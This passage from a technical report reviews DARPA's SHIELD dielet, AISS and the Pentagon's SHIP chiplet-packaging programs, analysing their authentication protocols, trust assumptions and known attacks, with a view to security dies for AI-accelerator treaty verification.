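It also leaves out the cost of design and masks, which the maker pays once, however many dielets it sells. If that cost were $5 million, it would add $2 to each dielet from a single wafer. The maker would have to sell 500 million dielets, or about 200 wafers' worth, to bring the added cost down to one cent each. The sub-cent price therefore depended on the electronics industry adopting SHIELD widely, which DARPA expected.

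Leef told AFCEA that a SHIELD dielet costs less than a penny, while existing security devices start at 25 cents. If the first price is for bare silicon and the second is for a packaged device, the gap is smaller, though an installed dielet might still be cheaper. The difference hardly matters for AI accelerators, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so even a $20 security die would barely affect the price. To keep the dielet tiny and cheap, SHIELD's designers gave up a battery, a connection to the host and most of its computing power. Designers of a security die for a treaty would not have to make the same sacrifices.

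### What became of the program

In early 2019 DARPA was testing two prototype dielets, Leef told Johnson (2019) in *Securing the supply chain with dielets and diamond dust*. In the AFCEA interview, Leef said that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, which on the government's nine-level scale means that a prototype has worked in conditions resembling its intended use. The technology was still well short of a product, and DARPA was looking for partners to develop it further.

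Leef said, without giving names, that a large defense contractor was considering SHIELD for tracking parts, that the planners of a major new military platform wanted to track its components from the start, and that some chip companies were discussing licenses. He also suggested using it for medicines, rare wines and luxury goods. SRI's part of the presentation by Bernstein and colleagues reads in places like a sales pitch to such customers. It describes a business that would sell tags and readers, maintain the equipment, manage the data and help brand owners prosecute counterfeiters.

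In the presentation, Bernstein also proposed connecting SHIELD to a blockchain, a record that many organizations share so that none of them can secretly change an old entry. Each time a part was made, inspected, delivered or installed, a scanner would read its dielet and add an entry. The system would use Hyperledger software and a design from IBM Research. Dielets would also be used earlier in production. Suppliers could attach them to blank wafers or masks, or the foundry could print them in the dicing streets to track a wafer through the plant until the saw removed them. Designers could copy the dielet's circuit into an unused corner of the host chip.

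According to the presentation, this could ensure trusted components from an untrusted foundry. But although a blockchain would make records harder to alter afterwards, which would help an investigator, it would not check whether an entry was true in the first place. A dishonest worker could scan a genuine dielet attached to the wrong wafer. If the foundry prints the dielets itself, the untrusted party is also making the device meant to monitor it. The scheme also would not show that a circuit matches its layout.

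DARPA now lists the program as complete. The program's page describes the goals and the three phases but names no product, customer or military system that uses the dielet, and gives no result for the trial with planted counterfeits. No public source documents a deployment or explains why the program ended at the prototype stage, if it did. DARPA commonly funds demonstrations and leaves production to others, and a military customer could have adopted the dielet without announcing it.

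### AISS: moving security into the host chip

Leef's next program at DARPA was Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS). DARPA planned to run it for four years as part of a $1.5 billion effort to renew American electronics. Leef wanted chip security to become "as common as fluoride in water". AISS would give chip designers software that builds protection into the chip itself, whereas SHIELD added a separate die to a finished chip.

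*Managing Security Trade-offs Against Economics of Chip Design* (Leef, 2022), a slide deck that postdates Leef's move to Microsoft, describes how this would work. The software adds a security engine to the chip's design. The engine is a block of circuitry with its own small processor, which connects to the host chip's internal wiring and acts as the host's root of trust. The customer can choose to have it hold keys, lock the host's logic until someone activates it, watch for forbidden activity, and carry an odometer, a circuit that shows how long the chip has been in use. The odometer would reveal a recycled chip without relying on traces of soldering heat. The customer can also update the engine's security policies after the chip is in the field.

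All this takes up silicon and power, so the software has to decide how much protection to include. In the most automated version, the designer gives weights to performance, size, power and security:

S(a × performance, b × size, c × power, d × security)

The program then searches billions of possible designs for the ones that score best on the combined measure S. The security term has four parts, which cover side channels (secrets leaking through a chip's power use or emissions), reverse engineering, supply-chain fraud and malicious hardware. In Leef's examples, a lawn sprinkler gets 1 out of 9 for security overall, while a guided projectile gets 7 overall and 9 for malicious hardware.

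Choosing the weights is easy, but the security scores they multiply are hard to measure. Design tools have estimated size and speed for decades, whereas Leef lists measuring security and quickly estimating how well a design resists attack among the problems that AISS still had to solve. A score for malicious hardware is especially doubtful, because the software would have to estimate how well the chip resists Trojans that nobody has thought of yet.

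An AISS engine could do much of what SHIELD's dielet could not, because it can observe and restrict its host. But the engine is not independent of its host, because the same company designs both and the same foundry makes both on one piece of silicon. A second party that distrusts the company or the foundry cannot have the engine made elsewhere, as it could if the engine were a separate die.

### Who pays for chip security

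Leef also explains in his slides why so few chips had much protection. The largest chip companies, such as Intel, Broadcom and Qualcomm, see a critical need and have large expert teams that build their own solutions. Medium-sized firms such as NXP, Cisco and Nokia recognize the problem but lack the expertise and have too little to gain financially. Defense contractors have deep expertise but in limited supply, and they apply it unevenly across chips. Makers of consumer devices, such as Ring and Fitbit, have no interest because they are rushing to market and have nobody in-house who could do the work.

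Leef offers no survey or sales figures for this, and the account supports the case for a program that Leef had run. It is still informed by a career in chip-design software. The account concerns chip security in general, so it does not explain what happened to SHIELD, but it points to a problem that SHIELD shared with AISS. A device maker that sells a product with a counterfeit chip inside may lose little, while the customer whose equipment fails loses a lot. Lowering the price of protection helps firms that want it but cannot afford it, such as those in Leef's second group, but does little for firms that see no reason to buy it at any price.

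Companies that design AI accelerators most resemble Leef's first group. They have the engineers to build their own security and good commercial reasons to do so, including protecting their designs and their customers' data. They have much less reason to include a die that somebody else designed in their packages, particularly one that reports on their customers or can switch the product off. SHIELD avoided that conflict by requiring almost nothing of the host chip.

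## How SHIELD authenticated a part, and whom it relied on

A SHIELD dielet had no connection to its host chip, so everything an inspector learned about the chip came from exchanging a few hundred bits with the dielet by radio. DARPA's first proposal for that exchange had a flaw that let a thief find out in advance whether inspectors would catch a fraud. The flaw was easy to fix, but it was much harder to avoid relying on the people who made the dielets, loaded their keys and kept copies.

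### One authentication

The steps below combine DARPA's 2014 outline with details that Bernstein and colleagues gave of the system SRI built.

1. An inspector holds the reader against the package, and its radio field powers the dielet.
2. The reader picks up the dielet's identifier. An Android phone or tablet that controls the reader sends the identifier to the server over an encrypted connection.
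3. The server sends back a challenge without encrypting it.
4. The dielet encrypts the challenge with AES, using its 256-bit secret key, and returns the result together with the status of its tamper sensors.
5. The server looks up its own copy of that dielet's key, encrypts the same challenge and compares the two results. It also checks the sensor status, and the inspector's screen shows whether the part passed.

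The challenge can safely be sent unencrypted, because someone who collects many challenges and replies still cannot work out the AES key or predict the reply to a new challenge. There are about 10^77 possible keys, too many to try.

DARPA's outline and Northrop's design include the sensor status, but Kane and colleagues list no tamper sensor on SRI's dielet. According to RFID Journal, Northrop's reader would collect the identifier, the proof of authenticity and the latest sensor readings in one exchange.

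A matching result proves that the dielet has the right key but doesn't show what kind of chip should be in the package, so the inspector also needs a record that links each dielet to a product. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small "Dielets"*, by Northrop's team, therefore describes an authenticity database as well as a central server. Anyone who could edit that database could pass off a cheap grade of chip as an expensive one without touching the chip.

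### How a thief could test a fraud in advance

DARPA's call for proposals included an example protocol specifying the exact sequence of messages between the dielet and the server. In *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD*, Jin and van Dijk (2019) showed that this protocol defeated the program's main goal of detecting and tracing tampering. They had posted an earlier version of the paper in 2015, the year SRI and Northrop won their contracts.

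In slides on the same work, Jin and van Dijk write the dielet's reply as

R = Enc(C) | Enc(S)

Here C is the challenge, S is the sensor status, Enc is encryption with the dielet's key, and the bar means the dielet sends one result after the other. The encryption is deterministic, so the same input and key always produce the same output. A thief who intercepts Enc(S) cannot read what the sensors have recorded, but can compare two replies to tell whether the record has changed.

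In Jin and van Dijk's "try-and-check" attack, a thief sends a challenge to a genuine part and stores the reply. The thief then cuts out the dielet, puts it in a counterfeit and sends the same challenge again. If the two replies are identical, the sensors did not register the move, and the counterfeit will pass inspection. If they differ, the thief throws the counterfeit away. The thief needs a reader but never contacts the server, so nobody learns of the attempt.

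Suppose a thief manages to move a dielet without disturbing its sensors once in ten tries. With no way to check which one worked, the thief would have to sell all ten counterfeits. Inspectors would catch nine, and investigators could try to trace each one back to its seller. With try-and-check, the thief sells only the one that passes. The sensors still make the fraud more expensive, because it uses up ten dielets instead of one, but they no longer expose the thief.

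Another weakness of DARPA's formula is that the second half of the reply does not depend on the challenge. Someone who controlled the link between the dielet and the server could record Enc(S) while the part was intact and insert it into every later reply. This would be difficult for a seller whose customers scan parts with their own readers, but easy for a distributor who scans stock and forwards the results.

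### A counter in every reply

The repair that Jin and van Dijk propose is to have the dielet count its replies and encrypt the count along with the challenge:

R = Enc(C | Counter) XOR S

XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. In a shortened example with eight bits, the last bit of S is 1 because the part has been too hot, and the other seven bits are always 0. On the dielet's seventh reply, the encryption produces 10110010, so the dielet sends 10110011. The server has the key, so it can also calculate 10110010. The first seven bits match, which shows that the dielet has the key, and the last bit differs, which shows that the part has been too hot. On the eighth reply, the same challenge produces a different encryption, say 01101100, and the dielet sends 01101101. A thief who compares the two replies learns nothing about the sensor, because the reply changes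 each time whatever the sensor has recorded.

The thief could still pose as a customer and ask the server whether the altered part passes, but the server would then record the identifier and the failed check. The counter also reveals experiments that bypass the server. If the server last recorded a dielet at a count of 7 and next records it at 30, someone has queried it 22 times in between. The reason may be innocent, such as a bad internet connection, but an investigator would want to know about the gap.

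In this version, the dielet and reader exchange 258 bits, compared with 448 in DARPA's example. (The 448 bits matches the total for a 64-bit identifier plus a challenge and two encrypted results of 128 bits each, the size of an AES block.) The reader also needs half as many rounds of communication with the server, and the dielet saves power by encrypting once instead of twice.

This requires some additional circuitry, which Jin and van Dijk list as 64 bits of permanent memory, an 8-bit counter, a random-number generator built around a single memory cell, and control logic. In a 32 nm process, this circuitry and the circuitry for their enrollment method together take up about 400 square micrometers, or 4 percent of the area DARPA allowed.

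An 8-bit counter has only 256 values, and the repair works only if no count is ever reused. The dielet must therefore keep a longer count in its permanent memory or eventually stop replying. A limit on replies would help protect the key, which an attacker can sometimes deduce by measuring a chip's power use over many encryptions. Jin and van Dijk say their design makes this harder by restricting the number of measurements. But an attacker could also disable a dielet by deliberately using up its replies. DARPA was willing to lose single dielets this way. Jin and van Dijk were more concerned about an attack on a whole batch, and added a separate read-out mode before authentication to prevent it.

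### Altering the reply on its way to the server

The repaired formula hides the sensor status from a thief, but by itself it does not prevent someone from changing the status in transit. In the eight-bit example, an attacker can flip the last bit of 01101101 to produce 01101100. The server then finds a perfect match in the first seven bits and no sign of heat. The attacker needs to know only the position of the sensor bit in the reply, not the key.

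SRI's encrypted connection would stop a stranger on the internet from doing this, but not the owner of the reader, who has the reply before the phone or tablet encrypts it. The expected users, according to RFID Journal, are manufacturers that check parts before building them into aircraft, and they have no reason to tamper with their own results. A distributor that scans its own stock to reassure customers might well have one.

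There is a standard way to prevent this, which is to put the sensor status inside the encryption:

R = Enc(C | Counter | S)

The server decrypts the reply and checks the challenge and the counter before it reads the status. If anyone changes one bit of the reply, AES decryption scrambles the whole block, and the challenge no longer matches. A 128-bit block can hold a 64-bit challenge, a counter and several dozen bits of sensor data, so the dielet would still encrypt only once.

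It is unclear whether either contractor's dielet had the flaw in DARPA's example. If SRI's dielet had no tamper sensor, a thief had no sensor status to test, but SRI's server also could not have detected that someone had moved the dielet unless the dielet broke. Northrop's dielet sent proof of identity and sensor data together, which is the combination the attack exploits, but RFID Journal does not report how Northrop encrypted them.

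Breakage gives weaker protection than a hidden sensor record, whatever the protocol. A thief who tries to move a fragile dielet can see at once whether it still replies, and can discard it if it does not. Fragility means the thief must try more dielets for each success, but it does not help anyone find the thief.

### Enrollment in two phases

SRI enrolled its dielets at wafer probe, so they could pass authentication before anyone fitted them to a chip. A thief who stole dielets on their way to the fitting facility could put them in counterfeits.

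Such a theft would be easy to miss. A thousand working dielets weigh about half a milligram, and under the assumptions of the earlier cost estimate, each wafer also produces about 600,000 defective ones. If a worker recorded the thousand working dielets as scrap and took them home, the production record would still look normal.

Jin and van Dijk also considered transit between the dielet factory and the fitting facility the main threat to enrollment. They proposed what they call the first concrete initialization protocol for SHIELD. Each dielet generates its own key and identifier with its random-number generator. A dielet can be initialized only once and is activated in two phases, so that the factory and the fitting facility can use an untrusted carrier.

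Because the dielets create their own keys, many can do so at once, which would have saved expensive machine time. Random identifiers could clash, but if they were 64 bits long, like SRI's, the chance of any duplicate among 500 million dielets would be less than 1 percent.

The protocol assumes that the factory and the fitting facility are both honest. The server also needs a copy of the dielet's key. Generating the key on the die removes the need to trust an outside supplier of keys, but whoever transfers the key to the server could keep another copy.

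### Whoever has the key can imitate the dielet

The server checks a reply by using its copy of the dielet's key to calculate what the reply should be. Anyone who has that copy can calculate the correct reply to any challenge, and so can imitate the dielet. Perfect encryption and unaltered messages would not prevent this, because the server and the dielet use the same secret.

Preneel's course slides, *Entity authentication and key establishment*, compare ways of proving identity, partly by whether the checker could impersonate the person being checked. Smart cards that share a secret key with the checker fail this test, while cards that use public-key cryptography pass it because the checker has only a public key, which can verify a reply but not produce one.

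The reader receives only a radio signal, so a forger could imitate the dielet with a larger, more expensive and more powerful chip, as long as it fits somewhere in the package. The server might detect the same identifier in two places. Jin and van Dijk's counter would also help, since the counts of the original and the copy would soon conflict. The counts would not conflict if the original were in a landfill or in a machine that nobody inspects again.

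Giving every dielet its own key limits the damage when an attacker extracts a key from one die, but the server stores all the keys. A 256-bit key and a 64-bit identifier take up 40 bytes, so the records for 500 million dielets would total 20 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Someone who copied the file could imitate any dielet in the system, and the real dielets would keep working as before.

DARPA originally planned for the electronics industry to own the server. SRI put its server on Amazon Web Services and stored the keys in Amazon's Key Management Service, which controls which accounts can use them. This is a reasonable defense against outside hackers, but an administrator who controls the checking software can also use the keys, because that software needs access to them. A government could also order Amazon or the administrator to cooperate.

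Sharing a key also makes old authentication records poor evidence. If the server's owner accuses a supplier of selling a part that failed authentication, and produces the challenge and the reply, the supplier can point out that the owner has the key and could have made up both. The Pentagon could accept this because it needed to satisfy only itself before rejecting a part.

### The trusted parties

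SRI's arrangement is the better documented of the two, and it relied on the following parties.

| Step | Trusted parties | What they could do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the dielet | SRI and its partner firms | Include a hidden command that reveals the key |
| Fabricating it | TSMC, in Taiwan | Add a similar command to the layout |
| Enrolling it | Whoever runs the wafer probe and sends the keys to the server | Keep copies of the keys |
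| Thinning, cutting and shipping | Firms that handle the dielets | Record working dielets as scrap and sell them |
| Fitting it to a chip | The SHIELD facility and the chip maker that supplies it | Put genuine dielets on counterfeit or rejected chips |
| Keeping keys and records | The server's administrators, and Amazon | Copy the keys, or change which product a dielet belongs to |
| Checking in the field | Whoever controls the reader and its software | Display a pass for a part that failed |

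The table omits the brokers, distributors and couriers who handle a part after it leaves the fitting facility because SHIELD, unlike Trusted Foundry, was designed not to rely on their honesty. It would have achieved this for simple substitution. A broker who swapped the part for an ordinary counterfeit could not supply the right key, so the next inspection would expose the fraud.

But SHIELD's users had to trust the people with access to the keys. A dishonest broker can corrupt the parts that pass through one warehouse, while someone with the server's key file can make convincing counterfeits of every protected product.

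How easily TSMC could have obtained the keys depends partly on where the wafers were probed. If TSMC or another company in Taiwan probed them, its staff might have seen the keys as they were loaded. If SRI did the work in the United States, TSMC would have had to alter the circuit to get the keys. An inspector would have a fair chance of finding such a change, since DARPA limited each dielet to 100,000 transistors, while a leading AI accelerator has tens of billions or more. But imaging the circuit requires destroying the die, so inspectors could examine only a sample, and a foundry might alter only some of the wafers.

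### From the dielet to the chip beside it

*Potential applications of Distributed Ledger Technology to the Defence Support Network* (2018) describes a "digital-physical gap" in schemes that track military parts with shared records. The record may show a valid serial number that nobody can alter, while the actual circuit board is a fake with the same number. The study adds that an opponent able to make a fake or malicious board could probably fake serial numbers too. It therefore left parts tracking out of its four main examples, though it described the idea as worth further work.

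A dielet narrows that gap considerably, because a forger cannot copy its secret key just by looking at it, as they could a printed number. The inspector still has to assume that the dielet and the host chip belong together.

An attacker could break that assumption by moving the dielet, but might find it easier to leave the dielet in place and replace the host chip. DARPA's program web page, *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, calls for sensors that register attempts to remove the package lid, unsolder the part or take images of it. The 2014 announcement gives light exposure as an example of what a sensor might record, though a light sensor might miss an attacker who opened the package in the dark.

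A well-equipped attacker could also leave the genuine part untouched and relay its replies. The counterfeit would contain a small radio that forwards the inspector's challenge to a real dielet elsewhere and sends back the answer. The dielet's short range would not prevent this, because the attacker could place a second reader right next to it. A radio signal travels 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so an inspector used to waiting a second or two would not notice the delay. A reader could detect the relay by timing the reply to within billionths of a second, but the dielet would then have to respond with very precise timing.

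Few counterfeiters would go to this much trouble over a $20 part. DARPA's stated goal for the program is to make counterfeiting too complex and time-consuming to be worth the cost. That standard is sensible for ordinary crime, and SHIELD could meet it without being unbreakable. It is much less reassuring against a government that wants to alter a few important chips and does not need to make a profit.

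Even when the dielet and the host have stayed together, authentication identifies the part without testing how it behaves. In SRI's demonstration, for example, the host chip was an FPGA. An attacker could load a malicious circuit into a genuine FPGA in its original package, and the dielet would reply exactly as before. Bernstein and colleagues include a false FPGA configuration in their chart of threats to chips. To detect one, an inspector would have to read the configuration from the FPGA itself. SHIELD's dielet could not do this because it had no wires to the host.

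### "Trusted components from an untrusted fab"

Bernstein and colleagues claimed in 2018 that SHIELD "can ensure trusted components from an untrusted fab". Whether this is true depends on what the foundry might do wrong.

The claim holds up fairly well against a foundry that makes extra host chips and sells them privately. Buyers will reject those chips unless they contain enrolled dielets, and the same is true of copies made in another plant, including copies with hidden functions. For this to work, the dielets must come from a source the host's foundry cannot access, and the facility that fits them must not accept more chips than the designer ordered. Somebody therefore still has to trust a foundry, though it can be a different one from the foundry that makes the host.

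SHIELD does not protect against a Trojan that the foundry adds to chips the designer ordered, because the fitting facility will give those chips genuine dielets too.

The presentation does include one idea for checking the host's behavior. Besides tracking parts, the shared blockchain would store the results of the chip's built-in self-tests and readings of its internal state during test programs. A later check could compare new results with the stored ones. This would give more information than the dielet's reply alone, because the results would probably differ if someone had substituted a chip with a different circuit or if the chip had developed a fault.

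But self-tests are designed to find accidental manufacturing defects, whereas a Trojan can be designed to stay inactive during testing. Suppose that a Trojan activates only when 64 signals in the chip take one specific combination of values. A test that tries a billion random combinations has about a 1 in 18 billion chance of activating it. The foundry could also study the self-test circuit, which is part of the layout it receives, and pick a combination that the tests never produce. And if the Trojan were already in the chip when the designer recorded the first results, later results would match them.

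## SHIP: separately made dies in one commercial package

SHIP, which the Pentagon began in 2019, required much closer cooperation between chip companies than SHIELD did. Intel connected dies from different companies in one package, where they constantly exchange data. A security die that monitors an AI accelerator would need similar connections. But SHIP's main purpose was to get better chips into weapons, and its prototypes provide more evidence about joining dies than about using one die to check another.

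### A business model, with prototypes to test it

The Pentagon buys many kinds of custom chips in small numbers, while the newest plants need commercial volumes to stay in business. In the slides *State of the Art (SOTA) Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP) Program*, Crum (2022), the official in charge, lists very limited access to leading-edge commercial production among the department's problems. SHIP was supposed to solve this with a "self-sustained business model" in which military customers could order customized parts that a company makes in its standard commercial flow. Crum describes the prototypes as "a tool to validate the model, not the end goal".

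Chiplets make such a model plausible. A radar company that needs one unusual function on an otherwise ordinary chip must pay for new masks for the whole chip if it uses a single-die design. With chiplets, it designs only the unusual die and takes the rest from a catalog. Each die can also use whichever process suits it. Crum's example package combines a 22 nm data converter and signal processor with 45 nm memory and a 65 nm controller.

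NSWC Crane (2019), the Navy laboratory in Indiana that ran the contracts, announced six companies for the first phase. Intel and Xilinx competed to make digital packages, while Keysight, GE Research, Qorvo and Northrop Grumman competed to make radio-frequency (RF) ones. The laboratory made the awards in under 90 days by using a type of agreement exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The P in SHIP stood for "Prototype" at that stage and later for "Packaging".

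By 2022 the program had three strands. Intel led SHIP Digital, Qorvo led SHIP RF, and a smaller strand called Secure Packaging handled classified and export-controlled designs.

### DARPA's CHIPS program and a shared interface

SHIP Digital drew on an earlier DARPA program called CHIPS (Common Heterogeneous Integration and IP Reuse Strategies), which is unrelated to the CHIPS Act of 2022. DARPA launched the program in 2016 to make chiplets from different companies work together. Two neighboring dies can exchange data only if their contacts line up and both use the same voltages and timing. Without a standard, each pair of companies has to work out these details again.

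In *Building Composable Chiplets* (Olofsson, 2025), the program's former manager recalls a "standards war" in 2017 over which interface to adopt. DARPA wanted each link to carry 10 gigabits a second with less than 5 nanoseconds of delay, and each millimeter of die edge to carry more than 1,000 gigabits a second. The program settled on Intel's Advanced Interface Bus (AIB). Intel published the specification and a reference design that anyone can download. Olofsson lists Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Sandia and two universities among its adopters.

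AIB specifies how bits cross from one die to the other, but companies that use it still have to agree on what the bits mean and on the overall arrangement of contacts on a die.

Intel used the interface to attach other companies' chiplets to its FPGAs. According to WikiChip Fuse's *DARPA ERI*, the partners included Jariet Technologies, which designed a chiplet that converts radio signals directly into digital data, and Ayar Labs, which supplied one that communicates by light. In the program's second phase, Intel did the same with a converter chiplet from Texas Instruments. Zhang and Flynn, in *Modular System Design in 2.5D*, describe a 16 nm test chip with AIB that their University of Michigan group made. They thought reusing dies could cut one-time design costs and development time by more than 70 percent each, but they present these as potential gains, not measurements.

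On one chiplet that Olofsson describes, each AIB channel measures 312.5 by 1,246.5 micrometers, about 39 times the area of a whole SHIELD dielet. Each channel has 96 signal contacts and 42 for power and ground. A security die that had to monitor an accelerator's internal traffic would therefore be much larger than a dielet even before it contained any security circuits, though it would still be small next to the accelerator.

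It would probably not use AIB either. Olofsson's 2025 comparison of interfaces marks AIB as "Abandoned?" and rates adoption of UCIe, a 2022 standard, as high. Olofsson expects UCIe to find a place in data centers but criticizes it as complex and expensive. Olofsson's company, Zero ASIC, is developing a rival approach.

### The first Intel package, die by die

In October 2020 the Pentagon chose Intel and Qorvo for the second phase. GovConWire's *DoD Awards $197M in Microelectronics Tech Dev't OTAs* puts their combined awards at $172.7 million. Qorvo (2020) valued its own agreement at up to $75 million, which would leave about $98 million for Intel. Intel said it would combine special-purpose government chips with its commercial products, using its packaging plants in Arizona and Oregon.

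The first result was MCP1 (for "multi-chip package"), a part for radar and electronic warfare. *Intel Agilex Direct Radio Frequency Multi Chip Package*, by Poonjolai, Jayavelmurugan and colleagues, describes its contents but does not name the outside company that supplied the converter. Jariet Technologies is the most likely candidate. It had designed a converter chiplet for Intel under CHIPS, and it sells a separate converter with the same number of channels and top speed as the one in MCP1.

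| Part | What it does | Designer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | Processes the signals, using a circuit that the customer configures | Intel | Intel, 10 nm |
| Data-converter tile | Turns radio signals into numbers and back, at up to 64 billion samples a second | An outside company, probably Jariet | Not named; GlobalFoundries makes Jariet's separate converter in the US at 12 nm |
| Transceiver tile | Exchanges data with the rest of the system | Apparently Intel | Not named |
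| EMIB bridges | Carry the wiring between dies | Intel | Not named |

"Tile" is Intel's word for a chiplet. The table has gaps, but Intel's Agilex FPGAs clearly came from several factories. Intel (2023) counted ten chiplets, four foundries, five manufacturing processes and three outside partners across the family.

EMIB stands for embedded multi-die interconnect bridge. A package's base, called the substrate, is made of organic material with fairly coarse wiring. One way to get finer wiring is to put a silicon interposer under all the dies, but Intel instead puts a small sliver of silicon, the bridge, under each place where two dies meet. The manufacturer makes a cavity in the substrate, glues in a bridge less than 75 micrometers thick, and builds the last layers of the substrate over it. The dies then go on top with their edges over the bridge. In an example from Poonjolai and colleagues,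 each layer of a bridge has room for 250 wires per millimeter of die edge.

They also tested whether the joints would last. Their test package had one large computing die, two smaller dies, two transceivers and two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined by eight bridges. AI accelerators have a similar layout, with memory stacks beside a large computing die. Each of the main tests exposed 240 packages to conditions such as 1,500 temperature cycles between −55 and 125 °C, or 1,500 hours at 150 °C, and none failed. MCP1 itself passed a slightly shorter set of tests on at least 135 units.

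This is good evidence that dies from different makers can last for years in one package. But the tests were for cracks, corrosion and worn-out joints, and a package containing a malicious die could pass them all.

Intel could also swap one die for another without redesigning the rest of the package. Poonjolai and colleagues show a version of a second package, MCP2, in which a custom chip replaces the FPGA to save power. This flexibility was one of SHIP's selling points, but it also means a dishonest packager could substitute a die with the same size and contacts.

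### Deliveries and follow-on programs

On 6 April 2023, Intel and Qorvo delivered their first prototypes to the defense contractor BAE Systems. NSTXL (2023), the company that manages the agreements for the Pentagon, said that BAE would be the first contractor to use the devices in an established military program, but did not name the program.

Intel said it had delivered six quarters early, which implies an original date of about October 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Crum's March 2022 slides, which listed fiscal year 2022 as the expected start of deliveries. That fiscal year ended in September, half a year before the ceremony. The contract may have allowed more time than the Pentagon's working plan, or some units may have arrived before the ceremony. Intel did not say which schedule it was using.

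Intel also claimed that the package was up to ten times better in size, weight and power than any other product on the market. Poonjolai and colleagues compare it with separate components on a circuit board, and put the saving at "8x-10x" in one place and up to eight times in another. A large saving is plausible because converting the signal directly removes several stages of bulky analog equipment.

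Qorvo's strand focused more on bringing existing packaging methods to the United States. According to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 524 IMAPS Examines the Dept of Defense SHIP Program* (2022), the company was setting up a US design center and a US assembly and test plant, with the program based in Richardson, Texas. The plant would use methods that Qorvo already ran in high volume offshore, and the Pentagon was paying for the move so that defense contractors could use them too. Crum calls the RF prototypes "pipe cleaners", meaning that they were intended to expose problems in the new production flow.

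Getting the devices into weapons required more programs. NSTXL's *DoW Rapidly Transitioning Microelectronic Technology into Field through STAMP* (2022) announced a pilot project, Stimulating Transition for Advanced Microelectronics Packaging (STAMP). It gave contractors early access to MCP1 and MCP2 so they could test the packages and work out where to use them. SHIP was developing four digital packages in all, according to NSTXL's *Access the Best Commercial Technologies for Military Applications*.

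Another program, STEAM PIPE, paid for new packages, each meant for a particular military system first and wider use later. The winners in March 2024 included BAE, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, Marvell's government business and Xilinx, according to NSTXL's *Strategic Transition of Microelectronics to Accelerate Modernization* (web page, 2022, later updated). NSTXL's *S2MARTS Project Overviews* lists Intel, Jariet and Raytheon as the winners of a second round in January 2025.

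It is still unclear whether the business model sustains itself. The SHIP designs became part of a commercial product line, and Microwave Journal's *Altera Introduces Next Generation Agilex 9 Direct RF Series SoC FPGA* describes a successor from Altera, the FPGA business in which Intel sold a majority stake in 2025. But the government has kept paying for each step from prototype to weapon, and neither the Pentagon nor Intel has published sales figures that would show whether military customers would order such packages without that funding.

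### What SHIP did about security

Crum gives the Secure Packaging strand one slide. The strand aimed to create a design path for packages that are classified or fall under ITAR, the US rules on exporting military technology. It was also meant to build up a "portfolio of security solutions" and demonstrate them in secure prototypes, but Crum does not identify the solutions on the slide. Crum's presentation has roadmaps for the Digital and RF strands but none for Secure Packaging, and NSTXL mentions only Digital and RF in its announcement of the 2023 deliveries. There are no known public results from Secure Packaging. Since the strand dealt with classified designs, it may have produced results that the Pentagon has kept secret.

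More is known about security work connected with SHIP Digital. In a January 2022 press release, CEVA, which licenses circuit designs, announced Fortrix SecureD2D, a block that lets chiplets authenticate each other. CEVA said the SHIP program had selected and deployed the block, and that Lockheed Martin and a large semiconductor company had adopted it. Poonjolai and colleagues do not mention the block in their account of MCP1, so it is unclear which package used it.

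Rajendiran (2022), in *CEVA Fortrix SecureD2D IP*, explains how it works. Every chiplet in the package contains a small controller, and a dedicated set of wires connects the controllers. One chiplet is the host, and a protected area of it stores the firmware (the basic built-in software) for all the others. When the package starts up:

1. The host chiplet authenticates a companion chiplet over the dedicated wires.
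2. If the companion passes, the host sends it its firmware in encrypted form.
3. The companion decrypts the firmware and starts work.

A counterfeit companion never receives usable firmware, a stronger consequence than SHIELD could impose. The block also supports ECDSA, a public-key signature method that avoids the weakness of SHIELD's shared keys.

But in this arrangement the main chip checks the smaller dies around it and controls whether they may run, while a treaty would need a small die that checks the main chip. CEVA's block includes both a "leader" and a "follower" version, so a designer could perhaps make the security die the leader. The accelerator's designer would then have to build in the follower and make the accelerator depend on it, and the security die's checks would rely on the designer having done so.

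Intel also paid outside researchers to attack its protections. A 2020 University of Maryland announcement, *Srivastava, Qu part of Department of Defense 'SHIP' Project hardware security team*, describes a three-year subcontract worth $699,895. Ankur Srivastava would try to defeat the logic locking on SHIP chiplets, either by calculating the key or by finding and removing the locking circuitry. Gang Qu would try to find and tamper with the watermarks, which are hidden marks in a circuit that let its owner prove where it came from. The announcement covers only planned work. The findings would be useful because *SAFE-SiP* (2025) argues that locking and watermarking work for single-die chips but work less well in packages with dies from several vendors.

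Both techniques protect a die's design from theft or misuse, but neither would allow one die to determine what another is computing. SHIP's documented prototypes combined dies from several sources, but the public records found so far describe no package in which an independent security die monitored or restricted a host.

Two newer Pentagon projects are closer precedents. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) describes GUARD, a $4.8 million project led by Northrop Grumman. It would pair a commercial Nvidia GPU with a "root of security" that checks whether conditions are safe before letting the GPU process critical information. The second, worth $7.8 million, would pay Idaho Scientific to develop a secure processor chiplet over three years to protect systems that rely on vulnerable commercial electronics.

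GUARD is an early-stage plan for something very like a security die that controls an AI chip. In 2025 the Pentagon rated the technology at readiness level 2 to 3 and was aiming for 5, one level below what Leef reported for SHIELD. MMEC's *GPU Unified Architecture for Resilient Defense (GUARD)* (2026), a fact sheet from the consortium that hosts the project, describes the prototype as still to be developed. The fact sheet lists Nvidia as a technical adviser on the GPU's security.

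GUARD also protects the GPU's owner. If an enemy captures a drone, the root of security should keep the enemy from reading the drone's data or altering its software. The drone's owner wants this protection, so has no reason to bypass it. Under a treaty, the GPU's owner would be the one suspected of violations and might have a reason to bypass the security.

### What a multi-maker package demands

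SHIP shows how much an AI accelerator's maker would have to do to get a security die into the package.

The two dies need a shared interface, and the accelerator's designer has to reserve space for it along the edge of the main die before the layout goes to the foundry, because the contacts are part of that layout. Under a treaty signed today, manufacturers could not add a fully connected security die to accelerators that already exist or whose designs are finished. Olofsson's complaint that no chiplets are on open sale also applies. Companies mostly design chiplets for particular partners, so the makers of a security die could not produce one version and expect it to fit every accelerator.

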